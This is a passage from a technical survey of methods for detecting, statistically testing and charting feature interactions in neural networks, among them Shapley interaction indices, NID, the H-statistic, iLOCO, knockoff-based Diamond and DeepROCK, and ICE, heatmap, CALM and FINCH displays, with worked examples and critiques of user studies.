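| Integrated Hessians | 0.128 | – |
| Shapley interaction index | −0.018 | 0.530 |

Archipelago did best on both tests, but the comparison favours it because people rated how positive a whole phrase was, which is what Archipelago's score measures. Shapley-Taylor measures what a combination adds beyond its parts, so it could be perfectly accurate about the network and still correlate poorly with the ratings. Integrated Gradients has no interaction scores and still did far better than the three interaction indices, which supports this reading. The test shows that Archipelago's scores match the way people read phrases, but not that it is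 better at measuring interactions.

### Computing the scores for more inputs

Like exact Shapley values, the exact Shapley-based indices need the model's output for every subset of inputs, which is 2ⁿ outputs for n inputs.

Computing Faith-Shap scores used to be slow and take a lot of memory, even with all the outputs available. Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, noticed that the weights in the formula depend only on the sizes of the groups of inputs. Their algorithm can therefore go through the inputs one at a time and keep track of two counts. It uses a tensor train, which stores a very large table as a chain of small ones.

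| Inputs | TT-FSI | Previous exact software |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 milliseconds | 2.5 milliseconds |
| 14 | 25 milliseconds | 2 seconds |
| 16 | 156 milliseconds | ran out of memory |
| 20 | 7.95 seconds | ran out of memory |

These times are for groups of up to three inputs. They don't depend on the model, so they evidently exclude the time needed to run it. With 20 inputs there are 1,048,576 subsets, and Kim and Lee averaged each output over 100 baseline rows, which requires about 105 million predictions. Kim and Lee put the practical limit at around 25 inputs, which is enough for many credit models but not for text or images.

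Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, fit a simpler model, also made of small linked tables, to the network's behaviour near the case they want to explain. This avoids running the network on every subset of features, and they can compute exact interaction scores for the simpler model in milliseconds. The accuracy of these scores for the original network depends on how good the fit is.

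The test used a network that predicts diabetes progression from ten inputs. The table gives the cosine similarity between the estimated and true scores, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. The comparison method, KernelSHAP-IQ, estimates the scores from a sample of subsets.

| Scores for | Heidari and colleagues' method | KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 model outputs |
|---|---|---|
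| Single inputs | 0.994 | 0.980 |
| Pairs | 0.637 | 0.633 |
| Triples | 0.143 | 0.175 |

The scores for single inputs are excellent, those for pairs are mediocre, and those for triples are close to useless. An auditor who checked only the single-input scores would be far too confident about the interactions. With ten inputs, evaluating all 1,024 subsets takes hardly more computation than the 1,000 outputs KernelSHAP-IQ used, so exact enumeration would have been better for explaining one patient. Heidari and colleagues' method makes more sense for explaining many similar cases, because it can reuse one fitted model for about 100 of them.

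Another shortcut is to select the most important inputs first and compute interactions only among those. Dhamdhere and colleagues did this for film reviews, using Integrated Gradients to choose the words. Selecting by such scores, unlike selecting by slopes, keeps both inputs of a simple product, but an input's positive and negative contributions can still cancel. In x2·x3 − x2·x4, with all inputs going from 0 to 1, x2 has a Shapley value of 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. If the auditor drops x2, leaving it at its baseline, both interactions disappear.

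Interactions are much harder to score in language models, where a prompt of 300 words has 44,850 pairs of words and around 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets. Two methods from 2025, SPEX and ProxySPEX, assume sparsity, meaning that only a few of the possible interactions have much influence. According to Baniecki and colleagues, both use Fourier expansions. Heidari and colleagues say that ProxySPEX fits a structured substitute for the model and extracts a small set of influential interactions from it.

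In a Fourier expansion, each word i has a sign si, which is +1 if the word is present and −1 if it is masked. The product x2·x3, which is 1 only when both words are present, becomes

(1 + s2 + s3 + s2·s3) / 4.

If only a few terms of the Fourier expansion are large, an algorithm can in principle find them from a tiny fraction of the subsets. But even a simple rule can have many terms. If a model reacts only when ten particular words appear together, the second-difference approach needs a single ten-way interaction, while the Fourier expansion has 1,024 terms, each of size 1/1,024. Sparsity therefore needs to be checked for each prompt. The auditor can mask new random sets of words, predict the outputs from the interactions found, and compare the predictions with the model's real outputs.

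### Baselines and correlated inputs

Changing a baseline can change both the size and the sign of an interaction score. For the product x2·x3 at x2 = 0.8 and x3 = 0.5, the pair's interaction score is 0.4 when both baselines are 0. If the baseline of x2 is 1 instead, the score is −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1. The sign here shows only whether the two inputs lie on the same side of their baselines, so a positive score doesn't show that the inputs generally reinforce each other.

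Correlated inputs cause larger problems. In the earlier example, the function is x1 + x2, and both inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5. For a person with x1 = x2 = 1, interventional scoring correctly gives the pair a score of zero, but observational scoring gives it −1, the same false interaction that the functional ANOVA formula for independent inputs produced.

Observational scoring can report an interaction with an input that the model doesn't use. If the model is x1 alone, revealing only x2 still moves the expected output to 0.5, so the pair's interaction score is 1 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.5. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) states more generally that the Shapley-Taylor index guarantees zero scores for unused inputs under interventional scoring but not under observational scoring.

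Sundararajan and Najmi describe an extreme case of observational scoring that can easily arise with precise measurements. If no two people share an exact value of any input, revealing one input identifies the person, so the expected output equals the final prediction. All inputs then get equal Shapley values, whatever the model does. Shapley-Taylor scores are just as uninformative. With ten inputs, each input would get the whole difference between the prediction and the average, and each of the 45 pairs would get −0.2 times that difference. Averaging over people with similar values helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the scores then depend on how similar these people have to be.

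Correlation between inputs can still affect interventional scores. Suppose x2 and x3 in the running example had a correlation of 0.5, and the auditor used whole rows of the data as baselines. The average output with both inputs hidden would rise from 0 to 1/6, and the pair's score at x2 = 0.8 and x3 = 0.5 would rise from 0.4 to 0.57. Drawing each baseline value independently from its own column would return the score to 0.4.

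Scientists who want to know how causes combine in the world need a different value function. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) defines v(S) as the expected outcome if someone set the inputs in S to their observed values, and adapts its method to Shapley interaction indices. This definition requires a causal model of how the inputs affect one another. An auditor who only wants to know whether a network combines two inputs doesn't need a causal model, and should use interventional scores with a stated baseline.

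## Testing whether an interaction is real

A high interaction score needs testing, partly because there are so many pairs to score. Thirty inputs form 435 pairs. If 20 pairs really interact and a test at the 5% level finds all of them, the other 415 will add about 21 false positives, so about half the list will be wrong. A ranking without a test has no natural cut-off. Rankings are also unstable, and *DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023) cites earlier findings that imperceptible changes to the data can rearrange them dramatically. Two inputs with strong individual effects can also get a high score as a pair without interacting.

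The usual way to handle a long list of tests is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times q/m, where q is the target rate and m the number of tests. It counts that result and all those before it as findings. With 435 pairs and a target of 0.2, the threshold for the twentieth p-value is 0.0092. The procedure assumes that the p-values are independent or positively dependent. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version drops this assumption but lowers that threshold to 0.0014. Both need valid p-values, which are hard to get for interactions in a neural network.

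### Two scores without error control

Tsang and colleagues proposed Neural Interaction Detection (NID), which calculates a score for each pair from the weights of a trained network:

NID(i, j) = Σ over first-layer units s of z(s) × min(|w(s, i)|, |w(s, j)|)

Here w(s, i) is the weight of input i in unit s, and z(s), the product of the absolute weights in all later layers, is an upper limit on how strongly the unit can affect the output. Taking the minimum makes a unit's contribution zero if its weight on either input is zero. The minimum also recovered more true interactions in the paper's experiments than five other kinds of average.

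NID can't tell whether units reinforce or cancel each other, because it ignores the signs of the weights. Consider two small networks:

max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, −x1 − x2) = |x1 + x2|

max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, −x1 − x2) = x1 + x2

The first has an interaction and the second is a plain sum, but NID gives both a score of 2.

Tsang and colleagues tested NID on ten simulated functions. It averaged an AUC of 0.92, where the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen interacting pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-interacting pair. Some of the errors arose because the network had modelled main effects through units shared by several inputs. Giving each input its own small network to absorb its main effect raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.996 on one function. The same change lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.70 on another function, because the small networks also absorbed most of a real three-way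 interaction.

Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, from 2008, works for any model. It uses partial dependence, which is the average output when one or two inputs are held at chosen values and the others vary as in the data. Let Pj, Pk and Pjk be the partial dependence on x_j, on x_k and on both, each shifted to average zero. Then

H² = average of (Pjk − Pj − Pk)² / average of Pjk²

In the running example, f = x1² + x2·x3 + 0.1·x4, the non-additive share of a pair's joint effect is 1 for the pair (x2, x3) and 0 for the pair (x1, x4).

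Because H² is a share, it can be large for a pair that hardly matters. If the product in the running example were 0.001·x2·x3, H² would still be 1, although the interaction's variance would be a million times smaller. The network's small random errors can also give two useless inputs a high H², so an auditor should report the numerator alongside the ratio. Like masking, the calculation combines input values that may never occur together. In Tsang and colleagues' comparison, the H-statistic averaged only 0.76, but they computed it on a separate rule-based model, which may explain part of the gap.

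### SFIT

Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Computationally Efficient Feature Significance and Importance for Machine Learning Models*, proposed the Single Feature Introduction Test (SFIT), which resembles AICO's stand-alone version and needs no retraining. The auditor hides every input, reveals x_j, and calculates for each case in a test set

Δj = (1 − β) × (error with everything hidden) − (error with only x_j revealed).

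An input x_j is first-order significant if a sign test shows that the median of Δj is above zero. The small number β helps keep the test from flagging useless inputs that the network uses slightly. To choose β, the auditor applies the test to networks with random weights and raises β until the test flags few enough inputs.

The second-order test pairs each input x_j that failed the first test with every other input. If the partner was significant, the auditor reveals the partner first and tests whether adding x_j reduces the error further. If neither was significant, the auditor reveals both together and compares the error with the error when all inputs are hidden.

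Horel and Giesecke simulated data with seven independent normal inputs and an outcome of 3 + 4·x1 + x1·x2 + 3·x3² + 2·x4·x5 plus a little noise. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 100,000 cases and tested it on 10,000.

| Input or pair | Median of Δ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.13 | 1.06 to 1.21 |
| x3 | 0.224 | 0.185 to 0.265 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.010 | 0.004 to 0.016 |
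| x4 and x5 | 0.048 | 0.035 to 0.060 |

SFIT found both interactions and, unlike LOCO, did not flag the two useless inputs. In 100 repetitions, however, a β of 0.01 worked well for the single inputs, while the weaker interactions needed about 0.001, so an auditor has to choose β carefully. On credit-card data with 75 columns, SFIT found 24 significant columns and no second-order effects.

SFIT tests whether a pair of inputs improves predictions, which can happen without an interaction. Suppose the outcome is 10·x1 + 0.5·x2, with independent standard normal inputs, and the network computes it exactly. While x1 is hidden, it dominates the error, so revealing x2 gives a positive Δ in only about 44% of cases (with absolute errors and β = 0.01), and the first-order test misses x2. Once x1 is revealed, adding x2 always removes the remaining error, so SFIT reports x1 and x2 as a second-order pair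 even though the function is a plain sum. By default, SFIT also skips pairs in which both inputs are already significant, because it is designed to find inputs that matter, not to list interactions.

### iLOCO

Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, extend LOCO from single inputs to pairs. Their score is

iLOCO(j, k) = Δj + Δk − Δjk,

where Δj is the rise in error after removing x_j and retraining, and Δjk the rise after removing both inputs. In the running example, removing x2, x3 or both always loses the whole product and raises the squared error by 1/9. The score is therefore 1/9 + 1/9 − 1/9 = 1/9. For x1 and x4, the two separate losses add up exactly to the joint loss, and the score is zero.

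When the inputs are independent and the loss is squared error, iLOCO equals the total variance of the functional ANOVA components that contain both inputs. This no longer holds when the inputs are correlated. The table gives an example with two standard normal inputs, assuming every model is perfect.

| Function | Correlation | Δ for each input | Δ for both | iLOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
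| x1 + x2 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 3.8 | −3.42 |
| x1 + x2 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x1·x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1·x2 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.81 | −1.43 |

When the correlation is 0.9, removing one input barely harms predictions because the other replaces it, but removing both does much more harm, so the score is negative. Little and colleagues treat this as a second use for iLOCO, since a strongly negative value can reveal two important inputs that LOCO misses. It did so consistently in simulations with correlations of 0.3 and 0.9. But the last row shows that a real product can also have a negative score, and the third row is worse for an auditor because a plain sum of negatively correlated inputs looks like an interaction.

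This may have affected one of their own examples. In data on how acceptable buyers find different cars, one of the top interactions was between "4 doors" and "5+ doors", which are one-hot columns of the same input. No car has both, so the columns are negatively correlated, and a positive score is not evidence that two different inputs interact.

To get a confidence interval, the auditor trains four models on half the data (with all inputs, without x_j, without x_k, and without both) and computes the score for every case in the other half. The interval is the average score plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. The method requires independent cases and a mild limit on extreme values. The normal approximation can fail if one of the inputs has no effect, which is the same problem that Dai and colleagues found in LOCO.

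Training separate models for every pair of inputs is slow. Little and colleagues' faster version trains thousands of small models, each on a random subset of cases and inputs. To predict without x_j and x_k, it averages the predictions of the models trained on neither input. With 10,000 cases and 500 inputs, this took about three minutes, compared with 91 minutes for the first version. However, the results describe the ensemble of small models, so an auditor can't use them to examine an existing network.

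In simulations with 500 cases and ten inputs, Little and colleagues counted how often each method ranked the pair x1, x2 first. Both versions of iLOCO did better than the H-statistic and Faith-Shap when the function contained a product of x1 and x2. In a third setting, the only interaction was a product of x1, x2 and x3, and Little and colleagues treated x1 and x2 as not interacting. Faith-Shap and the data-splitting version of iLOCO still ranked the pair first about a quarter of the time, which the paper describes as a weakness. But every pair in a three-way product interacts, so a perfect detector of non-additivity would rank each of the three pairs first about a third of the time. The fast version of iLOCO almost never ranked x1, x2 first, perhaps because each of its small models received only two of the ten inputs and so could not learn a three-way product.

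With enough data, the 90% intervals for a pair without an interaction covered the true value about 90% of the time. That check used only 50 repetitions, so the estimated coverage could easily be off by several percentage points. Computing a separate 90% interval for each pair also produces false positives when there are many pairs. The car data has 105 pairs of columns, and if none interacted, about five intervals would still lie entirely above zero.

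### Knockoffs, DeepROCK and Diamond

Knockoffs let an auditor control the false discovery rate without p-values. A knockoff is an artificial copy of an input column that meets two conditions. Swapping any inputs with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of the inputs and knockoffs unchanged, and the knockoffs carry no information about the outcome beyond what the real inputs carry. If age is correlated with income, the knockoff of age has the same correlation with income. A shuffled column loses that correlation, which caused the false alarms in Mandel and Barnett's permutation test.

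The auditor trains a new network on the real inputs and their knockoffs together, then scores all the pairs. Pairs that include a knockoff act as decoys, because any interaction found in them must be false. For a given threshold, the estimated false discovery rate is

(pairs with one knockoff − pairs with two knockoffs) / pairs of real inputs,

counting only pairs above the threshold and never pairing an input with its own knockoff. Thirty inputs give 435 real pairs, 870 pairs with one knockoff and 435 with two. If nothing interacted and all pairs were equally likely to score highly, the estimate would be (870 − 435)/435 = 1, which is correct. If 40 real pairs, 10 pairs with one knockoff and 2 with two exceeded the threshold, it would be 8/40, or 0.2.

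The estimate works only if real pairs that don't interact score like the decoys. Existing interaction scores violate this condition. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that two individually important inputs tend to score higher than two random ones, even if neither pair interacts. For example, NID gives x1 and x2 a score of 2 in the plain sum x1 + x2. A well-trained network gives knockoffs small weights, so the decoys score close to zero and too many non-interacting pairs pass the threshold.

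DeepROCK, the earlier of the two methods, divides each pair's score by the strength of its members:

calibrated score = |score of the pair| / √|score of i × score of j|

It also uses a first layer in which each input competes with its own knockoff, with both starting at equal weights. Diamond, the 2024 paper's method, also works with other kinds of model. It predicts each pair's score from the two inputs' scores, using a smooth curve for each, and keeps only the part that the curves can't explain. Chen and colleagues call this step non-additivity distillation. It relies on most pairs not interacting, because otherwise the curves would absorb real interactions.

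Diamond and DeepROCK were both tested on the ten functions from the NID experiments, with 30 inputs of which only ten mattered. Each dataset had 20,000 samples, half of them for training, and the target false discovery rate was 0.2. Over 20 repetitions per function, both methods kept the rate within the target. Without the correction, the scores found nearly all the real interactions but exceeded the target. Diamond's three competitors also exceeded it. Two of them combined permutation p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg and Benjamini–Yekutieli procedures, and the third applied knockoffs to single inputs and combined the results. Both methods were conservative, with actual rates well below 0.2 for DeepROCK, so they probably missed interactions that a more powerful method would have found.

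Chen and colleagues also report that Diamond kept its error rate under control with "invalid" knockoffs, made by shuffling each column separately. But the simulated inputs appear to have been independent, and a shuffled copy of an independent column is an almost perfect knockoff. The simulations therefore don't show how well Diamond would work with bad knockoffs of correlated inputs, which is the case that matters for most real data.

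On real data, nobody knows the full list of true interactions. Chen and colleagues used measurements of proteins and chemical marks on 7,809 stretches of fruit-fly DNA to predict which stretches switch genes on. For most types of model, three to five of Diamond's top five interactions were on a list of known physical interactions. Chen and colleagues explain several of the others as indirect, where two proteins each interact with a third. This is weak support, because so many interactions are known that it would be easy to find such a link for almost any pair. Diamond can't distinguish direct from indirect interactions.

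The interactions detected can also depend on the type of model. In records of 442 diabetes patients, three types of model showed signs of an interaction between body mass index and triglycerides (blood fats). A transformer instead showed signs of one between blood pressure and a type of cholesterol, and another between age and sex.

### Inference for boosting machines, more knockoffs and SAILS

Two methods from 2026 so far test only single inputs, but they show what can go wrong when auditors extend such tests to pairs. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies additive models that learn one curve per input from many small decision trees. Confidence intervals for these models usually come from the bootstrap, which retrains the model on resampled data. In simulations with five inputs, the bootstrap's 95% intervals covered the true value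 only 29% of the time. Fang and colleagues average the trees instead of adding them up, which let them derive how the curves vary in large samples. Their intervals covered the true value 95% of the time but were almost seven times as wide as the bootstrap's. The theory assumes that the true function is additive. Fang and colleagues consider isolated interaction terms a simple extension, but terms that share inputs would first need rules for separating main effects from interactions, such as those behind purification.

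Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, measure how strong a penalty must be to reduce each weight to zero, and use this to compare real inputs with their knockoffs. With 100 inputs, 33 of them relevant, and a target false discovery rate of 0.1, one of their filters had an actual rate of 0.15 for normally distributed inputs and 0.22 for skewed ones. Their knockoffs reproduce the correlations between inputs but not the shape of each input's distribution, which probably explains part of the difference. Combining ten trainings by majority vote brought the rate close to zero in these settings, but it could still exceed the target in further simulations with skewed inputs.

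SAILS, a surrogate method by Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), can examine interactions between pairs of inputs in an existing model. The auditor selects one input and divides its range into intervals. For every case in an interval, the auditor moves the input from the interval's lower end to its upper end and records how much the output changes. If the input has no interactions, this change is the same for every case in the interval. If the change varies, SAILS fits a smooth curve for each of the other inputs to explain the variation. In the running example, the change per unit of x2 equals x3, so only the curve for x3 slopes.

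SAILS then tests whether each curve is flat, combines the p-values across intervals, and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure across inputs. Heiß and colleagues call the result a heuristic because the test assumes random errors and a trained model's outputs have none. An auditor could probably make even a trivial interaction statistically significant by running more cases through the model. The method also becomes less reliable when inputs are strongly correlated or when three or more of them interact.

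### Was iLOCO the first?

iLOCO, introduced by Little and colleagues, may well be the first method to put confidence intervals on a measure of non-additivity for any type of model without assuming a distribution for the data, although correlation can make that measure misleading. Their broader claim, that no earlier method existed for statistical inference on feature interactions, is wrong if taken literally. Two-way analysis of variance has tested interactions in linear models since the 1920s. SFIT gave confidence intervals for pairs of features in any trained model in 2019, though these measure how much a pair helps prediction rather than non-additivity. In 2023, DeepROCK controlled the false discovery rate for interactions in neural networks, but it produces a list of interactions without intervals.

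### Choosing a test

| Method | New training needed | Main assumptions | What a positive result is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| NID | None | Large shared weights imply an interaction | The network |
| H-statistic | None | Outputs for unusual combinations are meaningful | The network |
| SAILS | None | Weak correlations, only pairwise interactions | The network |
| SFIT | None | Independent cases, a suitable β | Whether the pair helps the network predict |
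| iLOCO | Three extra models per pair, or an ensemble | Independent cases, inputs close to uncorrelated | The world, as far as the models can learn it |
| DeepROCK and Diamond | One model with twice as many inputs | Accurate knockoffs, few real interactions | The world, as far as the model can learn it |

A bank's auditor doesn't need a p-value to show that two inputs interact in an existing network, because a single second difference D that is clearly not zero proves it. Almost every pair of inputs in a typical network interacts slightly, so the auditor should decide beforehand what size of interaction matters, such as one percentage point of default risk, and report the pairs that exceed it.

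Scientists who want to learn about the world need a test, because a network can learn an interaction from noise. Diamond is the best choice for searching many pairs if good knockoffs are available. For a few pairs chosen in advance, iLOCO gives a confidence interval as well as a test result, but the scientist should check the correlation between the inputs before interpreting the sign of the iLOCO score. Repeating either analysis with a different type of model is worthwhile, because the diabetes results changed with the model type.

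## Charts of interactions and how well people read them

An auditor who has found that a network multiplies x2 and x3 still has to explain this to the analyst. An interaction score is a single number, but a chart can show more, including that raising x2 increases the output when x3 is positive and decreases it when x3 is negative. This reversal does not appear at all in some common charts, and many people misread others. It is easy to work out what each chart would look like for the running example, f = x1² + x2·x3 + 0.1·x4, with independent inputs uniform between −1 and 1.

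### Average curves and individual curves

A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output at each value of an input, the same averages that the H-statistic uses. For x2, the curve is flat at 1/3 because its effects in records with positive and negative x3 cancel. An analyst who saw only this plot would conclude that x2 has no effect on the output.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot skips the averaging and draws one line per record, showing how that record's output changes with x2. For a record with x3 = 0.9 the line rises with a slope of 0.9, and for a record with x3 = −0.9 it falls just as steeply. If the auditor shifts the lines so that they all meet at x2 = 0, they form a fan. The same procedure for x1 gives parabolas that coincide, so the plot distinguishes a curved effect from an interaction. The fan doesn't show which input x2 interacts with, so the auditor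 has to colour the lines by x3, then by x4 and so on, and see which colouring matches the order of their slopes. With hundreds of records the plot also becomes cluttered.

Averaging can hide discrimination too. Suppose a lender's model scores women lower than men below the age of 40 and higher above it, and the differences cancel out on average. Its partial dependence plot for sex would be flat. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) cites research showing that single-input plots can be manipulated to conceal discriminatory behaviour.

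### Heatmaps

A heatmap puts x2 on one axis and x3 on the other, and uses colour to show the output for every combination of the two. For x2·x3, with red for positive and blue for negative, the two corners where the inputs have the same sign are red and the other two are blue, with a pale cross between them where either input is near zero. Heatmaps are the standard display for the pairwise terms in GA2Ms, which are models that add up one curve per input and one heatmap per selected pair. To make one for a network, an auditor can fit a GA2M to the network's outputs or calculate the partial dependence for two inputs at once.

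The auditor has to choose between showing the pure interaction, with the main effects removed, and the combined effect of both inputs. For x2·x3 they look the same, because neither input has a main effect. They differ for the earlier model that outputs 1 when two yes-or-no inputs are both 1, and 0 otherwise. With all four combinations equally common, the two heatmaps would contain these numbers:

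| First input | Second input | Pure interaction | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

In the pure version, people with neither risk factor get the same colour as people with both. An analyst who takes red to mean high risk would be badly wrong about a quarter of all cases. The combined version avoids this mistake but makes it hard to see whether there is an interaction. In 5·x2 + x2·x3, for example, the colours run from −6 to 6 and the interaction accounts for at most 1 of that. The combined version is better for judging cases, but an analyst needs the pure version, with the main-effect curves next to it, to see whether the network treats two inputs jointly.

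Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, tested whether doctors could check a GA2M before a hospital used it. Twelve doctors from one German hospital department watched a ten-minute video, then examined four curves and four heatmaps from a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die in hospital. They judged several yes-or-no statements about each chart's important properties and were right 83% of the time, with no large difference between curves and heatmaps. Guessing would give 50%, so we would expect a score of 83% if they knew about two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest.

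Seven comments were complaints that the heatmaps showed only a weak signal without sharp borders. The heatmaps looked this way partly because Hegselmann and colleagues chose to use the same risk scale for them as for the curves, which left large areas pale. A separate colour scale would fix that, but it would make a trivial interaction look as strong as a large one.

The doctors also had to decide which charts to keep in the model, and they hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.01. Half of the charts contradicted medical knowledge, and the doctors read these about as well as the others. Hegselmann and colleagues think some doctors accepted only charts that matched their medical knowledge, while others kept most charts and planned to treat the predictions with caution. An audit that relies on experts to remove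 bad interactions therefore needs a rule for what counts as bad, even if every expert can read the charts.

People without technical training did much worse. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, interviewed 32 of them about twelve kinds of explanation, printed on cards. One card showed a heatmap of how two inputs, such as age and body weight, jointly affect a prediction, such as diabetes risk. Only a few participants could read it correctly. *EUCA* doesn't give a number, and the cards contained placeholder content, so this is an impression from interviews, not a measured error rate.

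The same participants immediately understood bar charts of single-input scores, which leave out interactions, but some then wrongly assumed that the inputs acted independently. One person saw a high score for blood sugar and a lower one for calorie intake, and planned to focus on blood sugar alone.

### A separate curve for each condition

Regional effect plots simplify the fan of ICE lines by using a condition on another input to split it into groups of similar lines, then drawing one average curve per group. Auditors often choose the condition by shifting each line to an average of zero and measuring how far the lines typically deviate from their average curve. For x2 this deviation is 1/3 across all the data, and splitting at x3 = 0 halves it to 1/6. The chart then has two straight lines, with a slope of 0.5 for positive x3 and −0.5 for negative x3.

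These lines are approximations. At x3 = −0.9, raising x2 by 0.6 changes the true output by −0.54, but the line for negative x3 gives −0.3. Together the two lines reproduce 75% of the variance of x2·x3. Splitting each half again gives four lines, which together reproduce 94%.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces a model made entirely of such curves, called a conditionally additive local model, or CALM. In its main example, predicting hourly bike rentals, the chart for the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 a.m., the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. A model with a single curve for the hour would have to average the two.

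Training a CALM takes three steps. First, a black-box model is trained on the data. Next, an algorithm searches for conditions that reduce the spread of that model's ICE lines, and keeps those that noticeably improve an additive approximation of the model. Finally, the CALM's curves are fitted to the original data, so they describe the CALM's own predictions rather than the black box's. An auditor with an existing network should therefore use regional effect plots, or fit the curves to the network's outputs.

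Across 24 datasets, CALMs were never clearly less accurate than models with one curve per input, but they were less accurate than a leading GA2M on 11. CALMs give people less to read, adding about eight curves on average, while the GA2M added about 15 heatmaps. More conditions improve accuracy but quickly make the chart unreadable. In the bike example, two, four and eight curves for the hour closed 43%, 62% and 71% of the gap between the one-curve model and the black box, but the CALM paper acknowledges that nobody can take in eight curves at a glance. Retraining the model can also change the conditions. Across five trainings on overlapping parts of the data, the full set of conditions stayed the same for 71% of inputs.

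A CALM shows an interaction in only one of the two inputs' charts. If the chart for x2 has separate lines for positive and negative x3, the chart for x3 is a flat line with a vertical dotted line at zero. The dotted line marks a hidden jump of anywhere from −1 to 1, depending on x2. A reader who starts with x3 has to notice the mark and then find the chart for x2. The jump is also artificial, since the interaction, x2·x3, changes smoothly.

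In a user study, 25 people answered questions about the bike model, first with conditional curves and then with a GA2M's curve and heatmaps. They were right 54% of the time with the conditional curves and 34% with the heatmaps. The gap was widest for a question about how a prediction changes, which asked how long it takes for the hour to lower the prediction by 50 rentals (40% against 12%). Among the 13 people who rated themselves advanced or expert, the scores were 65% and 31%. These percentages come from only two questions, so it is easy to convert them into numbers of correct answers:

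| | Conditional curves | Curve and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the prediction falls by 50 | 10 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Other question | 17 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| Both questions, self-rated advanced or expert | 17 of 26 | 8 of 26 |
| Both questions, everyone else | 10 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

The last row, calculated by subtraction, shows that nearly the whole advantage of the conditional curves came from the self-rated experts. The other 12 people did about equally badly with both displays. The paper presents the experts' result as a sign that the advantage holds even for people who are used to heatmaps. It could equally mean that conditional curves help only people who already know how to read charts of models. The groups are too small to tell which interpretation is right.

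Another problem is that all participants saw the conditional curves first, after instructions and five warm-up questions on a simpler model, where they scored 83%. The heatmaps had no such warm-up, which favours the curves. On the other hand, practice with the bike data may have helped participants read the heatmaps, though tiredness may have made it harder.

### FINCH

FINCH is an interactive tool that explains one case at a time by filtering the data. It starts with a curve of the average prediction against one input, such as predicted bike rentals by hour. The user adds a second input, and FINCH draws a new curve from records that resemble the current case on that input, such as weekend records. Adding a third input narrows the records further, for example to weekends in winter. Each step uses at least the 50 most similar records, or 5% of the data if that is more. Only the starting curve,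 the previous curve and the newest one stay visible, so the chart remains readable with any number of inputs.

For a case with x3 = 0.5, the curve for x2 starts flat and becomes a line with a slope of about 0.5 when the user adds x3. For a case with x3 = 0, the curve stays flat. An analyst who picked only the second case would see no sign that the network multiplies x2 and x3.

An optional view separates the main effect of the new input from its interaction with the earlier ones. It moves the previous curve up or down by the new input's average effect and highlights the remaining gap between that curve and the new one. In the running example, x3 has no average effect, so the view correctly highlights the entire slope.

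FINCH uses only real records, which avoids impossible combinations such as July in winter. However, correlated inputs can produce false interactions, as they did with the functional ANOVA formula for independent inputs. In the same example, f = x1 + x2 with a correlation of 0.5, the starting curve for x1 is 1.5·x1. When x2 = 1, the new curve is x1 + 1. Moving the starting curve up by the average effect of x2, which is 1.5, gives 1.5·x1 + 1.5. FINCH would highlight the difference, −0.5·(x1 + 1), as an interaction, although the function is a plain sum.

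Kleinau and colleagues tried the tool with five machine-learning experts. All of them quickly understood the filtering for one input and, with some help, for several. They gave the tool 82 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. But all five struggled with the view that separates main effects from interactions, and only three eventually felt they understood it. Fewer may have actually understood it, because feeling that one understands a chart is weaker evidence than answering questions about it correctly. Kleinau and colleagues conclude that the view may need significant reworking or a longer tutorial.

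### Charts of Shapley values

A SHAP dependence plot has one dot per record, with the value of x2 on the horizontal axis and its Shapley value on the vertical axis. With baselines drawn from the data, the Shapley value of x2 in the running example is x2·x3/2, so the dots fill a bow-tie shape between two crossing lines. Vertical spread at a given x2 indicates an interaction, and colouring the dots by x3 shows that x3 is the other input involved. The plot shows only half of the interaction, because the other half is assigned to x3. If x2 interacts with several inputs, they all add to the spread, and colouring by one of them can explain only part of it.

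Drawing an average line through the dots removes the interaction again. The line for x2 is flat, like the partial dependence curve. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) measured how much error this can add in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*. For a network that predicts bike rentals, adding up each record's own Shapley values gave an error of 0.37. Replacing these values with the average for each input value raised the error to 1.02.

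The most common charts of Shapley values explain a single prediction and don't show interactions. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them in two experiments with 546 people in total, using predicted house prices. A bar chart shows each input's score as a separate bar. A waterfall plot places the bars end to end to show that they add up to the prediction. A force plot puts all the bars in one row, with positive and negative scores on opposite sides.

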